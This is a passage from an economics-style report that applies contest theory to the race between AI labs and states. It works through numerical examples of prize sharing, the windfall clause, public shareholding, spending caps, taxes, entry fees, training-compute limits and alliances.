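The audits could also reduce the risk by getting labs to do more for safety. If every lab's safety share rose from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even if the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research. That is a larger reduction than one lab could achieve by restraining itself almost completely, so an agreement that doesn't limit speed could still be worth having. Adding a common rule on research would lower the risk to 4 percent.

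Labs have less reason to wait when the technology is safer. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk would end up at 66 percent.

These figures show what more safety work would achieve, but not whether audits would lead labs to do more of it. The model takes the safety share as given. If labs could choose it, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, since their payoffs in the model don't include customers' payments, and so auditors would have nothing to correct.

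Audits might also help labs trust one another. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them. An auditor who measured each lab's unreleased models could shorten that period of secrecy, but only if rivals learned the results. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

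## Winner-take-all and shared prizes

The White House Accord does not change the reward for winning. A race might also slow down if the gap between the winner's and losers' rewards were smaller, because labs spend money to gain that difference. How much it slows depends on how the labs share the prize.

### Flat shares and proportional shares

Suppose two labs compete for $100 billion in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and agree to split $40 billion of it equally whoever wins. The winner then gets $80 billion and the loser $20 billion, so winning is worth $60 billion more than losing. Each lab spends $15 billion instead of $25 billion, and its average payoff rises from $25 billion to $35 billion.

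If n labs split a fraction s of the prize equally, each spends

r(n − 1)(1 − s)V/n²,

so spending falls by exactly the fraction s. The same holds in an all-pay auction, where the two labs' average budgets would fall from $50 billion to $30 billion.

This works only if a lab gets its share regardless of effort, which is not true of Naudé and Dimitri's second prize. Suppose instead that the labs divide the whole prize in proportion to their spending. A lab that cares only about average returns values a guaranteed share of the prize as highly as the same percentage chance of winning all of it, so both labs still spend $25 billion. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) shows that the two contests have the same equilibrium, although participants in its laboratory experiment spent less when they shared the prize.

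Splitting the prize in proportion to effort cuts average budgets from $50 billion to $25 billion in a race that the largest effort would otherwise win outright. But labs that share a market may have as much reason to race as they would for a single prize if each improvement wins them more customers.

Flat shares also discourage corner-cutting. In Polborn's model with two players, r = 1 and π = 3, the safest equilibrium has a 23 percent risk of catastrophe. Splitting half the prize equally would lower the risk to 13 percent. Giving that half to causes neither player valued would lower it only to 18 percent, because the players would also have less to lose from a catastrophe.

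### How to split a prize by rank

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one. He never stated what the prizes were meant to achieve. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) asked how an organizer should divide the prize money to get the most total effort, in a contest where the highest effort wins first prize, the next highest wins second, and so on.

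"The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests" (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) assumes that each contestant's ability is known only to that contestant. If costs are linear, meaning that every unit of progress costs the same, or concave, meaning that each unit costs less than the one before, the organizer should put all the money into first prize. A second prize encourages contestants of middling ability, who have a realistic chance of coming second, but it makes the ablest contestants try less hard because they lose less by missing first place.

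The effect is easy to see with three labs, each equally likely to be efficient, paying $1 billion for a unit of progress, or inefficient, paying $2 billion. Baranski and Goel's formulas give these average amounts of progress:

| First, second and third prizes ($ billion) | Efficient lab | Inefficient lab | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100, 0, 0** | 45.8 | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| **75, 25, 0 (Galton's ratio)** | 36.5 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
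| **50, 50, 0** | 27.1 | 10.4 | 18.8 |
| **40, 40, 20** | 10.8 | 4.2 | 7.5 |

In the table, moving money from first prize to second reduces racing, but paying the lab that comes last reduces it far more. Each lab is guaranteed at least the last prize whatever it does, so Baranski and Goel subtract that amount from all the prizes before they analyze a contest.

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) studied identical contestants with convex costs, meaning that each unit of progress costs more than the one before. They found that making the prizes more unequal always reduces average effort in such contests, which seems to contradict Moldovanu and Sela's result. A regulator who split the first prize in two could therefore speed labs up.

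Convex costs are plausible for AI. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, doubling the pace takes four times as much computing power. Suppose three identical labs each pay x²/100 billion dollars for x units of progress:

| First, second and third prizes ($ billion) | Average progress per lab | Average progress of the fastest lab |
|---|---|---|
| **100, 0, 0** | 50.0 | 75.0 |
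| **50, 50, 0** | 55.5 | 66.8 |
| **40, 40, 20** | 35.1 | 42.3 |

With a single prize, labs vary widely in how much they spend, and the largest budgets buy little progress per dollar. Two equal prizes make budgets more even, so the average lab makes more progress for the same money, but the fastest lab makes less. An earlier abstract of *Turning up the heat* (Strack 2017) likewise links stronger competition to lower average effort and riskier outcomes. If danger comes mainly from the leading lab, a second prize may still make the race safer.

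Baranski and Goel explain why the two theorems differ. Identical labs that know they are identical expect no profit if the last prize is zero, so together they spend $100 billion on average however the organizer divides the money between first and second place. The division affects only how much progress that spending produces. When abilities are private, an efficient lab also keeps some profit. In the example with two types, its expected profit rises from $12.5 billion with a single prize to $18.75 billion with two equal ones because it can win second place cheaply, and this larger profit means the labs spend less.

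If abilities are private and costs are convex, these effects oppose each other. Suppose that x units of progress take x²/100 units of computing power, and that the two types of lab pay $1 billion and $2 billion per unit of computing power. Replacing a single prize with two equal ones then reduces average progress only from 41.7 to 41.3, but reduces average computing power by a quarter. Baranski and Goel show that when labs differ only in the price they pay for computing power, a single prize leads them to use the most of it, whatever the shape of the cost curve.

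These complications disappear when there are only two contestants. Moldovanu and Sela note that effort then depends only on the difference between the two prizes, so moving any money from the winner to the loser reduces effort.

### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains from AI is the windfall clause of O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would promise, before any of them had a serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. The rate would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year:

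| Profits as a share of gross world product | Donated from each extra dollar |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.1%** | Nothing |
| **0.1% to 1%** | 1 cent |
| **1% to 10%** | 20 cents |
| **Above 10%** | 50 cents |

In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion owes $488 billion under its promise. If a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching that position by 2060 and then owed the same sum every year, the promise would have cost it about $650 million in expected present value. That was about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

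The clause would barely slow a race. A donation of $488 billion is just under 10 percent of the profit, so it would cut spending in a Tullock contest by about a tenth. O'Keefe and colleagues had other aims, mainly to help people who lose their jobs and to limit inequality. They also wanted companies that sign to stay competitive and always gain from earning more. A clause strong enough to slow the race would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.

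Bova, Müller and Harack make a stronger case for the idea in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which adds a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. A safe win is worth 1, a loss to a safe winner 0.5, and a disaster 0.

1. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, its rival can win by going just below s − 0.2. This gives the rival a payoff of about s − 0.2, compared with 0.5s if it accepts defeat.
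2. The rival prefers to win this way if s is above 0.4. The leader therefore keeps its safety at 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time.
3. Now suppose that the winner must donate half the prize, and that both teams value a world in which the entire prize goes to good causes at 0.8. A safe win is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and a safe loss 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.
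4. The rival gains by undercutting the leader only if 0.9(s − 0.2) is more than 0.65s, which requires s to be above 0.72. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.72.

The leader gives away half its prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because a disaster is much less likely. Pledging about 65 percent of the prize would let the leader be completely safe.

Teams might also sign the pledge before they know who is ahead. With two teams, capabilities ranging up to 2 and an enmity of 0.5, a race without a pledge has a 23 percent risk of disaster and gives each team an expected payoff of 0.58. Pledging the whole prize removes the risk, so the teams gain if they value the donated prize at more than 0.58. A company indifferent to the causes receiving the prize would presumably value it at 0.5, the same as losing to a safe rival, and would refuse. With five teams, the risk without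 a pledge is 45 percent and the expected payoff is 0.33, so the same company would sign. Bova and colleagues find more generally that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

A leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway has nothing to gain from making a pledge at that stage. The result also depends on disaster being as bad for a company as the model assumes. Executives who think the risk is near zero would see the pledge only as money given away.

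### Giving the public shares

Recent proposals have focused more on company stock than on future profits. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put that stock in a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026).

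These plans could spread wealth widely without slowing the race. If a fund owns 5 percent of a lab, the other shareholders get 95 percent of any winnings but also bear 95 percent of the spending, so their best budget stays the same. The same is true if the fund owns 50 percent. However, a fund that owned half of every lab could change the outcome by using its votes, because it would gain nothing from one lab beating another.

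Labs that owned part of each other would have less reason to race. If each of the two labs in the $100 billion contest held 20 percent of the other, each would spend $18.75 billion instead of $25 billion, because winning would reduce the value of its stake in its rival. Competition authorities might well object, since shared ownership would also weaken the labs' reasons to compete on price and quality.

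### Technology for a laggard that stays out

A leader could also reward a rival for not racing. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stop pursuing transformative AI. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both sides face fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new systems.

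Cash often works less well. While the laggard is being paid to stand still, the leader pulls further ahead, until it no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or resume racing before the payments stop. It could also take a single large payment and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. (For some values in the model, however, only cash works.)

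In some cases, a leader and a laggard will cooperate only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

In the same example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If losing lowered it by only 1, the leader would have too little to fear from a race and would not share, whatever the size of the gap. Narrowing the difference between winning and losing slows an ordinary contest, but in this example it would undo the sharing agreement that prevents a race.

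Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only barred them from acquiring any, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances and security guarantees also helped keep the number low. Some studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

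### If the winner doesn't pay

A promise to share affects the race only to the extent that labs believe it. If they think the winner has a one-in-four chance of honoring a 40 percent flat share, they behave as though the share were 10 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes, creative accounting and deliberate breach. Bova and colleagues add that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

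If competitors exchange shares before the race, the loser doesn't have to rely on a later donation, but it still needs courts that can protect its rights as a shareholder. The more power AGI gives its owner, the harder any of these contracts is to enforce. The laggard's threat to resume racing does not depend on courts, but it disappears once the leader has finished.

Pledging to share the prize also puts a lab at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. If only one of two labs pledges half of a $100 billion prize to causes it doesn't value, it spends $11 billion against its rival's $22 billion and wins only a third of the time. Bova and colleagues therefore propose a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, which would give each competitor a veto.

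### Who gets a share

Sharing the prize can attract more contestants to a race. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, point out that only the strongest contestant expects a profit when whoever makes the most effort wins the whole prize, whereas every participant expects one when prizes are proportional. Weak contestants therefore have more reason to enter when the prize is shared.

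A flat share attracts entrants too if only competing labs can claim it. With a $100 billion prize, r = 1 and an entry cost of $4 billion, sharing 40 percent of the prize has very different effects depending on who receives it:

| Who receives the 40 percent | Labs that enter | Total spending on effort ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody (the winner keeps everything)** | 5 | 80 |
| **All competing labs, equally** | 11 | 55 |
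| **The public, whoever competes** | 3 | 40 |

Sharing the prize among the labs reduces spending but more than doubles the number of labs, which could increase the total danger if each lab adds its own risk. Sharing it with the public reduces both spending and the number of labs. Limiting an agreement to labs already competing on a fixed date would also avoid attracting newcomers, although it would protect the incumbents from competition.

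### Power and security

Part of what AGI offers its owner may be harder to divide than money. Cason and colleagues give leadership positions and medical discoveries as examples of inherently indivisible achievements. Bova and colleagues assume a divisible prize, though they suggest it could include market share or economic power as well as profit.

Suppose AGI would earn the winning lab $40 billion and give it control it values at $60 billion. If the two labs split the profit equally, winning is still worth $60 billion more than losing, so they spend 60 percent as much as they would without sharing. To remove the difference, the winner would have to pay the loser $50 billion, more than the $40 billion it earned.

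States may find even that kind of compensation unacceptable, because a rival's military advantage could threaten whatever they receive. Under the nuclear treaty, five states kept their weapons, and the others accepted civilian technology and, in some cases, an ally's protection. A state that gave up the race to AGI would need similar confidence that the winner could not, or would not, use the resulting power against it.

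## Caps, taxes and entry fees

A regulator that can't change what AGI is worth to its owner can still cap each lab's spending, tax it, or charge labs an entry fee. In an all-pay auction, a cap can make labs spend more, even though it looks like the most direct of these policies.

### A cap that raises total spending

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, asked whether limits on campaign contributions reduce the total that lobbyists pay. In the earlier example, lab A values the prize at $100 billion and lab B values it at $60 billion. With no cap, they spend $48 billion in total on average, and lab B often stays out because lab A can always outbid it. The next case caps each lab's spending at $29 billion.

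1. If both spend 29, they tie and each wins half the time. A comes out 50 − 29 = 21 ahead on average, and B comes out 30 − 29 = 1 ahead.
2. Neither lab may spend more, and a lab that spent less would lose for certain.
3. Both therefore spend exactly 29, and the total rises to 58.

The cap stops A from outbidding B, so B no longer has a reason to stay out. B's average budget rises from 18 to 29, while A's falls only from 30 to 29.

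| Cap | A's average budget | B's average budget | Total | Larger of the two budgets, on average | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30 | 18 | 48 | 36 | 70% |
| **50** | 30 | 18 | 48 | 36 | 70% |
| **29** | 29 | 29 | 58 | 29 | 50% |
| **20** | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

With any cap below 30, half of B's value, each lab spends the full cap. Total spending is then twice the cap, so it is above 48 for caps between 24 and 30 and below 48 only for caps under 24.

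A cap between 30 and 60 changes the pattern of bids but not each lab's average spending. If both labs always spent a cap of 50, B would lose 20 on average, so the labs randomize instead. A spends 50 a third of the time, B does so a fifth of the time, and otherwise each spends at most 40.

Che and Gale suggest that a limit on research spending could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner. A cap of 29 raises combined spending by a fifth but cuts the larger budget from 36 to 29. In AI, such a cap would slow the race if its pace depends on the leader's budget, but it could still add danger if every lab's research carries its own risk.

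A tighter cap can also attract new competitors. Suppose a third lab, C, values the prize at 55. At a cap of 20 it stays out, because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth only 18.3. At a cap of 18 it joins, and total spending rises from 40 to 54. To bring the total below 48, the regulator would have to set the cap under 16.

### When caps reduce spending

A regulator usually has to write a rule before it knows how much each lab values winning. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matejka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) shows that a lower cap then always reduces expected total spending, even though it raises the total for some combinations of values. Suppose the value each of two labs places on winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each lab knows only its own value. Under a cap of 25, a lab with a value of 60 raises its bid from 18 to 25, because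 it can now tie with the strongest rivals. A lab with a value of 100 cuts its bid from 50 to 25. Averaged over all values, the total falls from 33 to 29.

Che and Gale's result also holds only if labs that spend the same amount have equal chances of winning. If customers preferred A's system whenever the two budgets were equal, A could win for certain by spending 29. B would stay out 71 percent of the time, and total spending would average 26 instead of 58. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) similarly finds that when a politician favors one lobbyist, tightening a cap that already binds always reduces expected contributions.

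Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that the effect disappears in a Tullock contest with r = 1, where luck helps decide the winner. With values of 100 and 60, a cap of 20 cuts A's budget from 23.4 to 20 and raises B's only from 14.1 to 14.6, so the total falls. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, find that an organizer who wants to maximize total effort should set no cap. That is encouraging for a regulator who wants less effort, since it implies that a cap won't raise the total.

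A cap is therefore most likely to backfire when a small advantage decides the race and the cap is just low enough to give a weaker lab an even chance. In the experiments in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2016), caps and favorable tie-breaking rules made weaker contestants significantly less discouraged, which supports at least the first half of Che and Gale's argument.

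### Caps that labs can exceed at a cost

Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, argue that real caps are often flexible, meaning that contestants can exceed them by paying a fine or by finding a less efficient way to compete. They use the example of Ehud Barak, whose party received a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance laws after he won Israel's 1999 election, but who kept the office.

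With a flexible cap, the stronger lab, A, can still outspend the weaker lab, B, so B has no new reason to compete. Suppose each lab pays a fine of one dollar for every dollar it spends above 29. As without a cap, their total outlay averages 48 and A wins 70 percent of the time. But about 6 of the 48 goes to fines, so spending on the race itself falls to about 42. A strict cap of 29 would raise that spending to 58, so a regulator who wanted a slower race would do better with the fine.

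In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) accept this result but show that a flexible cap can still raise total costs when one side can compete more cheaply than the other. Even then, a cap enforced by fines doesn't change total costs, because a lab that raises money easily also pays fines easily. A cap enforced by prison sentences can raise them, because prison is equally bad for both sides and so narrows the gap between them.

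For example, suppose both labs value the prize at 100, and a unit of progress costs A 0.6 and B 1. If executives at either lab face a personal penalty they consider as bad as losing 0.5 for each unit their lab makes beyond 50, the labs' total costs, including the penalties, rise from 60 to about 67. Their combined progress falls from 80 units to 78, so a regulator might still accept the higher costs in return for slower progress.

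Che and Gale add that total costs also rise if the cap binds only the stronger side. A limit on computing power could have this effect if the leading lab relied mainly on large training runs and its rival on clever researchers.

### Taxing effort or taxing the prize

Taxes avoid the problem of ties at a cap. The table compares them for two labs in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100. Outlay means effort plus any tax on effort.

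| Policy | Each lab's effort | Each lab's outlay | Each lab's average payoff | Average tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **100 percent tax on effort** | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **50 percent tax on the prize** | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

A 100 percent tax doubles the price of effort, so each lab buys half as much and spends the same in total. Neither lab is worse off, because its rival's lower effort offsets the tax it pays. The government collects 25 that the labs would otherwise have spent competing with each other. By Kaplan and Wettstein's reasoning, the same tax on both labs in an all-pay auction would also halve effort and leave their spending and chances of winning unchanged.

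A tax on the prize reduces effort by as much as a tax on effort does, but the labs bear the cost, so they have more reason to lobby against it or move abroad. Like Naudé and Dimitri's tax on unfriendly AGI, it also comes due only after somebody has won, whereas a tax on effort raises money during the race.

A tax on profits can reduce spending much less than a tax on the prize. If both labs can deduct their spending, and the government refunds half of what the loser spent, a 50 percent tax halves both the gains and the costs of racing, so each lab still spends 25. If only the winner can deduct its spending, each spends 20. Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, work out when taxes on profits or on contest spending leave effort unchanged.

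If only one of the two labs pays the 100 percent tax on effort, total effort falls from 50 to 33. The taxed lab's effort falls to 11 and its rival's to 22, so the rival wins two times in three. According to this model, a country that taxed only its own labs would slow the race, but a foreign lab would probably win it. The race could also become more dangerous if the untaxed lab is the more reckless one.

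### Entry fees

An entry fee is a fixed charge for taking part, such as the price of a license to train the most advanced models. Once a lab has paid it, the fee has no effect on its best budget, so it works only by keeping labs out. Suppose the prize is 100 and each lab has a fixed cost of 4. Labs enter a Tullock contest with r = 1 as long as they can break even:

| Policy | Labs that enter | Each lab's effort | Total effort |
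|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| **Entry fee of 6** | 3 | 22 | 67 |
| **Entry fee of 20** | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| **100 percent tax on effort** | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| **50 percent tax on the prize** | 3 | 11 | 33 |

The fees reduce total effort but make each remaining lab race harder. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) models a contest in which contestants differ in ability and the organizer decides how many to admit. The top contestant's effort is greatest when only two are admitted and the winner takes all. A regulator who used fees to reduce the race to two labs might therefore make the leader go as fast as possible. In the table's example, a fee above 21 would leave only one lab, with no rival to outspend.

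Fees also tend to leave the labs most eager to win in the race. In Polborn's model, these labs determine how much every lab cuts corners, so a fee that removed only the less eager labs would not make the rest more careful.

A modest fee can still deter labs from joining a race they expect to end badly. The third firm in the earlier example expected only slightly less harm from joining than from staying out, so a fee worth about 6 percent of the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe would keep it out.

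### The price of computing power

A tax on effort requires measuring effort, and computing power is probably the easiest part to measure. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several possible taxes, including taxes on data centers' electricity and on the number of calculations each company runs. It also discusses a tax on the tokens, or fragments of text, that companies sell to users. A token tax would be a poor way to slow the race, because it would make serving customers less profitable and so give labs a reason to move chips into research.

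Even a tax on research computing can backfire, because labs may cut safety research along with the rest. In the earlier example from Jensen and colleagues, where safety and performance scale equally well with computing power, a higher price helps only if θ, the safety cost of better performance, is above 1. The general condition is

θ > α/β,

where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. If safety scales only half as well as performance, any θ above 0.5 is enough.

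Jensen and colleagues cite many studies of how performance scales with computing power but far fewer on safety, so nobody can say with confidence which side of the line AI is on. Exempting safety research from the tax would avoid the problem only if inspectors could tell it apart from other research.

Governments could also charge labs different prices, through subsidies or cloud contracts. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the lab less worried about disaster is often safer than helping its more worried rival. When the more worried lab gets the subsidy, the other cuts corners on safety to keep up. The less worried lab feels less pressure to do this if it gets the subsidy itself, and the more worried lab won't sacrifice much safety to catch it.

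A chip maker or cloud provider with few competitors could set such prices without new legislation, but it would be giving up sales for public safety. A government has a better motive, but it can usually tax only what happens on its own territory and would have to estimate the harm from racing to set the rate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of that harm unpriced, although the revenue could still pay for better regulators.

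### Limits on training runs

Several proposed treaties would cap computing power directly, usually by limiting the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two loosest would ban those above 10²⁷.

In an all-pay auction, a limit at the looser end of such a range could be worse than none. A cap just below what the leader would use may change nothing or encourage a follower, and only a much lower cap reliably reduces spending. A limit on each run also lets a lab do many smaller runs or look for better algorithms.

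*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes rules meant to block these alternatives. They would set a separate limit on further training of existing models and restrict larger permitted runs to a list of approved techniques. An international authority would monitor these runs. Governments could look for hidden runs using satellites, other intelligence, and methods for checking what particular chips are doing.

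Enforcing a ban requires both detecting a forbidden training run and responding to it. If the penalty is a fine that a government is willing to pay, the ban works as a tax. It would be a true cap only if other countries could stop the run, which would be hardest against the states most capable of building AGI.

### The Pigouvian matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme that needs no power to compel anyone. (A Pigouvian charge makes people pay for the harm they cause to others.) A matchmaker would arrange deals in which labs share computing power, data or discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on research into preventing misalignment. Labs would take part because arranging such deals themselves is slow and expensive.

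Sharing also brings dangerous systems sooner, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected damage from the time saved. If two labs are worth $1 trillion each and a deal makes each worth 5 percent more, the total gain is $100 billion.

1. If the labs' values grow by 50 percent a year, a 5 percent gain brings each lab's system forward by about a tenth of a year. The formula adds the two together to get a fifth.
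2. If losing a year of safety research raises the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points, the deal raises it by 1.2 points.
3. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion, the fee is $60 billion and the deal goes ahead. At $10 trillion, the fee is $120 billion, more than the labs gain, so they refuse.

Making the deal larger or smaller doesn't help, because the fee and the gain change in the same proportion. In this example, no deal is worthwhile if a disaster would cost more than about $8 trillion, and a catastrophe that killed much of humanity would cost far more. The correct fee would then stop every deal and raise no money. A lower fee would fund research but also let labs speed up without paying for all the added risk. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee, but acknowledges there is no agreed way to estimate the damage.

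The research could add to the problem by also making AI more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of it does, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. The proposed safeguard is to fund only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general gains in capability.

The matchmaker can punish labs that go behind its back only by excluding them from future deals. That might work among a few companies that expect to deal with one another for years, but it does not penalize a lab for racing alone. Kapelko also concedes that national AI programs could ignore the matchmaker, though the American and Chinese programs would be unlikely to cooperate with each other anyway.

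## Alliances and free-riding within them

Kapelko's matchmaker arranges deals between labs that remain rivals, but labs or countries can also join forces against a common rival. Each member of such an alliance decides how much to contribute. Because each member's spending also helps the others, each has a reason to free-ride, leaving the spending to its partners. In the simplest model of a group contest, a group's effort is the sum of its members' contributions, and Tullock's formula with r = 1 gives each group's chance of winning. How much free-riding weakens an alliance depends largely on whether its members have to divide what they win.

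### Prizes that allies enjoy in full

Some benefits of winning don't shrink when more allies share them. If a coalition's AGI protected every member from attack, each would get the full protection. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, analyzed contests for such prizes. Suppose four allies face a single rival, and victory is worth $100 billion to the rival and to each ally. The allies spend A in total and the rival spends B.

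1. One more dollar from any ally raises the alliance's chance of winning by B/(A + B)², which is worth 100B/(A + B)² to that ally.
2. The allies stop when this equals one dollar. The number of allies doesn't appear in the condition.
3. The rival stops when 100A/(A + B)² = 1, so A and B are both 25.

A lab without allies would also spend $25 billion against this rival, so the alliance wins half the time whether it has one member or forty. The allies might pay $6.25 billion each, or one of them might pay the full $25 billion.

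If allies value victory differently, the one that values it most pays for the whole effort. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the United States and 60 to a partner. The United States spends until another dollar would bring it only a dollar of benefit. That dollar would bring the partner only 60 cents, so the partner contributes nothing. If the partner did contribute $10 billion, the United States would spend $10 billion less, so on these assumptions a coalition is no stronger than its most eager member would be alone.

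### Prizes that allies have to split

If the four allies split the $100 billion equally, each gains only $25 billion from victory. Their condition becomes 25B/(A + B)² = 1, while the rival's stays the same. Together, the two conditions give A/B = 25/100, so the alliance spends $4 billion, the rival spends $16 billion, and the alliance wins 20 percent of the time.

Each ally's average net payoff is $4 billion, the same as if all five labs competed separately, each spending $16 billion and winning a fifth of the time. The alliance therefore leaves its members no better off, but it raises the rival's average net payoff from $4 billion to $64 billion.

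Many prizes combine both kinds of benefit. If half the value of AGI were security that every ally enjoyed in full and half were money split among the four, each would value victory at 62.5. The alliance would then win 38 percent of the time.

Allies can counter free-riding by rewarding those who contribute more. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, examined how such rules affect total spending. Under the rule that Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, attributes to Nitzan, a fraction α of the prize goes to the members in equal shares and the rest in proportion to their contributions. For four allies against one rival, the alliance's chance of winning works out at (4 − 3α)/5. In billions of dollars, the results are:

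| How the allies divide the prize | Alliance spends | Rival spends | Alliance's chance | Each ally's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equally (α = 1)** | 4 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| **Half equally, half by contribution** | 25 | 25 | 50% | 6.25 |
| **By contribution (α = 0)** | 64 | 16 | 80% | 4 |

If allies divide the prize entirely by contribution, they compete with one another for shares as hard as if they had no alliance. Their payoff is highest when they divide half the prize by contribution and half equally, which leads them to spend as much together as a single lab would. This holds for any number of allies facing one rival.

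An alliance that shares its prize equally does especially badly against one that rewards contributions. When two four-member alliances with these rules compete for a $100 prize, there is an equilibrium in which the equal sharers spend nothing. The other alliance's members spend a total of $75 competing for shares of a prize they are certain to win, and an equal sharer who spent a dollar would get back only 33 cents on average. This example contradicts *Rent-seeking with non-identical sharing rules* (1991), which concludes that no equilibrium exists when one group uses each rule.

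### When larger groups do better

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, point out that this fits poorly with the maxim of divide and conquer, since the fragments of a divided enemy should then fight harder. They explain the maxim with convex costs, meaning that each additional unit of effort is harder for a member than the last. A large group can therefore do the same work with less total strain by spreading it among more members.

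Suppose each participant pays x²/100 billion dollars to make x units of progress, and a side's chance of winning is its share of all progress. Four allies who would split the $100 billion prize equally then make 8.8 units each, for about $0.8 billion apiece. Their lone rival makes 35.4 units for $12.5 billion. Both sides make the same total, so each wins half the time. If costs rose with the cube of progress instead of the square, the alliance would win 61 percent of the time.

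Esteban and Ray prove that if costs rise more steeply than in the quadratic case, the larger group is always more likely to win, even when its members split the whole prize. Each member still gains less than it would in a smaller group. In the quadratic example, an ally gains $11.7 billion on average and the rival gains $37.5 billion.

*The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) shows that a small fixed cost of taking part can bring back Olson's problem if members have to split enough of the benefit. In the same example, an ally that expected its three partners to keep contributing would drop out if taking part cost it more than about $1 billion.

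The advantage an alliance gets from having more members also depends on those members working separately. If they all funded one project whose pace grew with the square root of its total budget, diminishing returns would apply to the project as a whole instead of to each member's work, and the alliance would win only a third of the time. Free-riding could therefore do more damage to a shared computing cluster than to separate national programs whose results add up.

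### The alliance puzzle

Allies who win may also fight each other over the prize. *Brothers in Arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) analyzes what happens when two allies facing one rival expect such a fight. With a prize of $100 billion, the analysis starts from the allies' victory and works backward.

1. If the alliance wins, its two members compete for the whole prize in a second Tullock contest. Each spends 25 and comes out 25 ahead on average.
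2. Each ally therefore values defeating the rival at 25. With a peaceful equal split it would be 50.
3. The allies together spend 4 on the first contest and the rival spends 16. The alliance wins 20 percent of the time, down from 33 percent with a peaceful split.

Each ally's average payoff is $3 billion, but it would be $11 billion if all three labs competed separately. This makes it puzzling that any lab would join an alliance on these terms.

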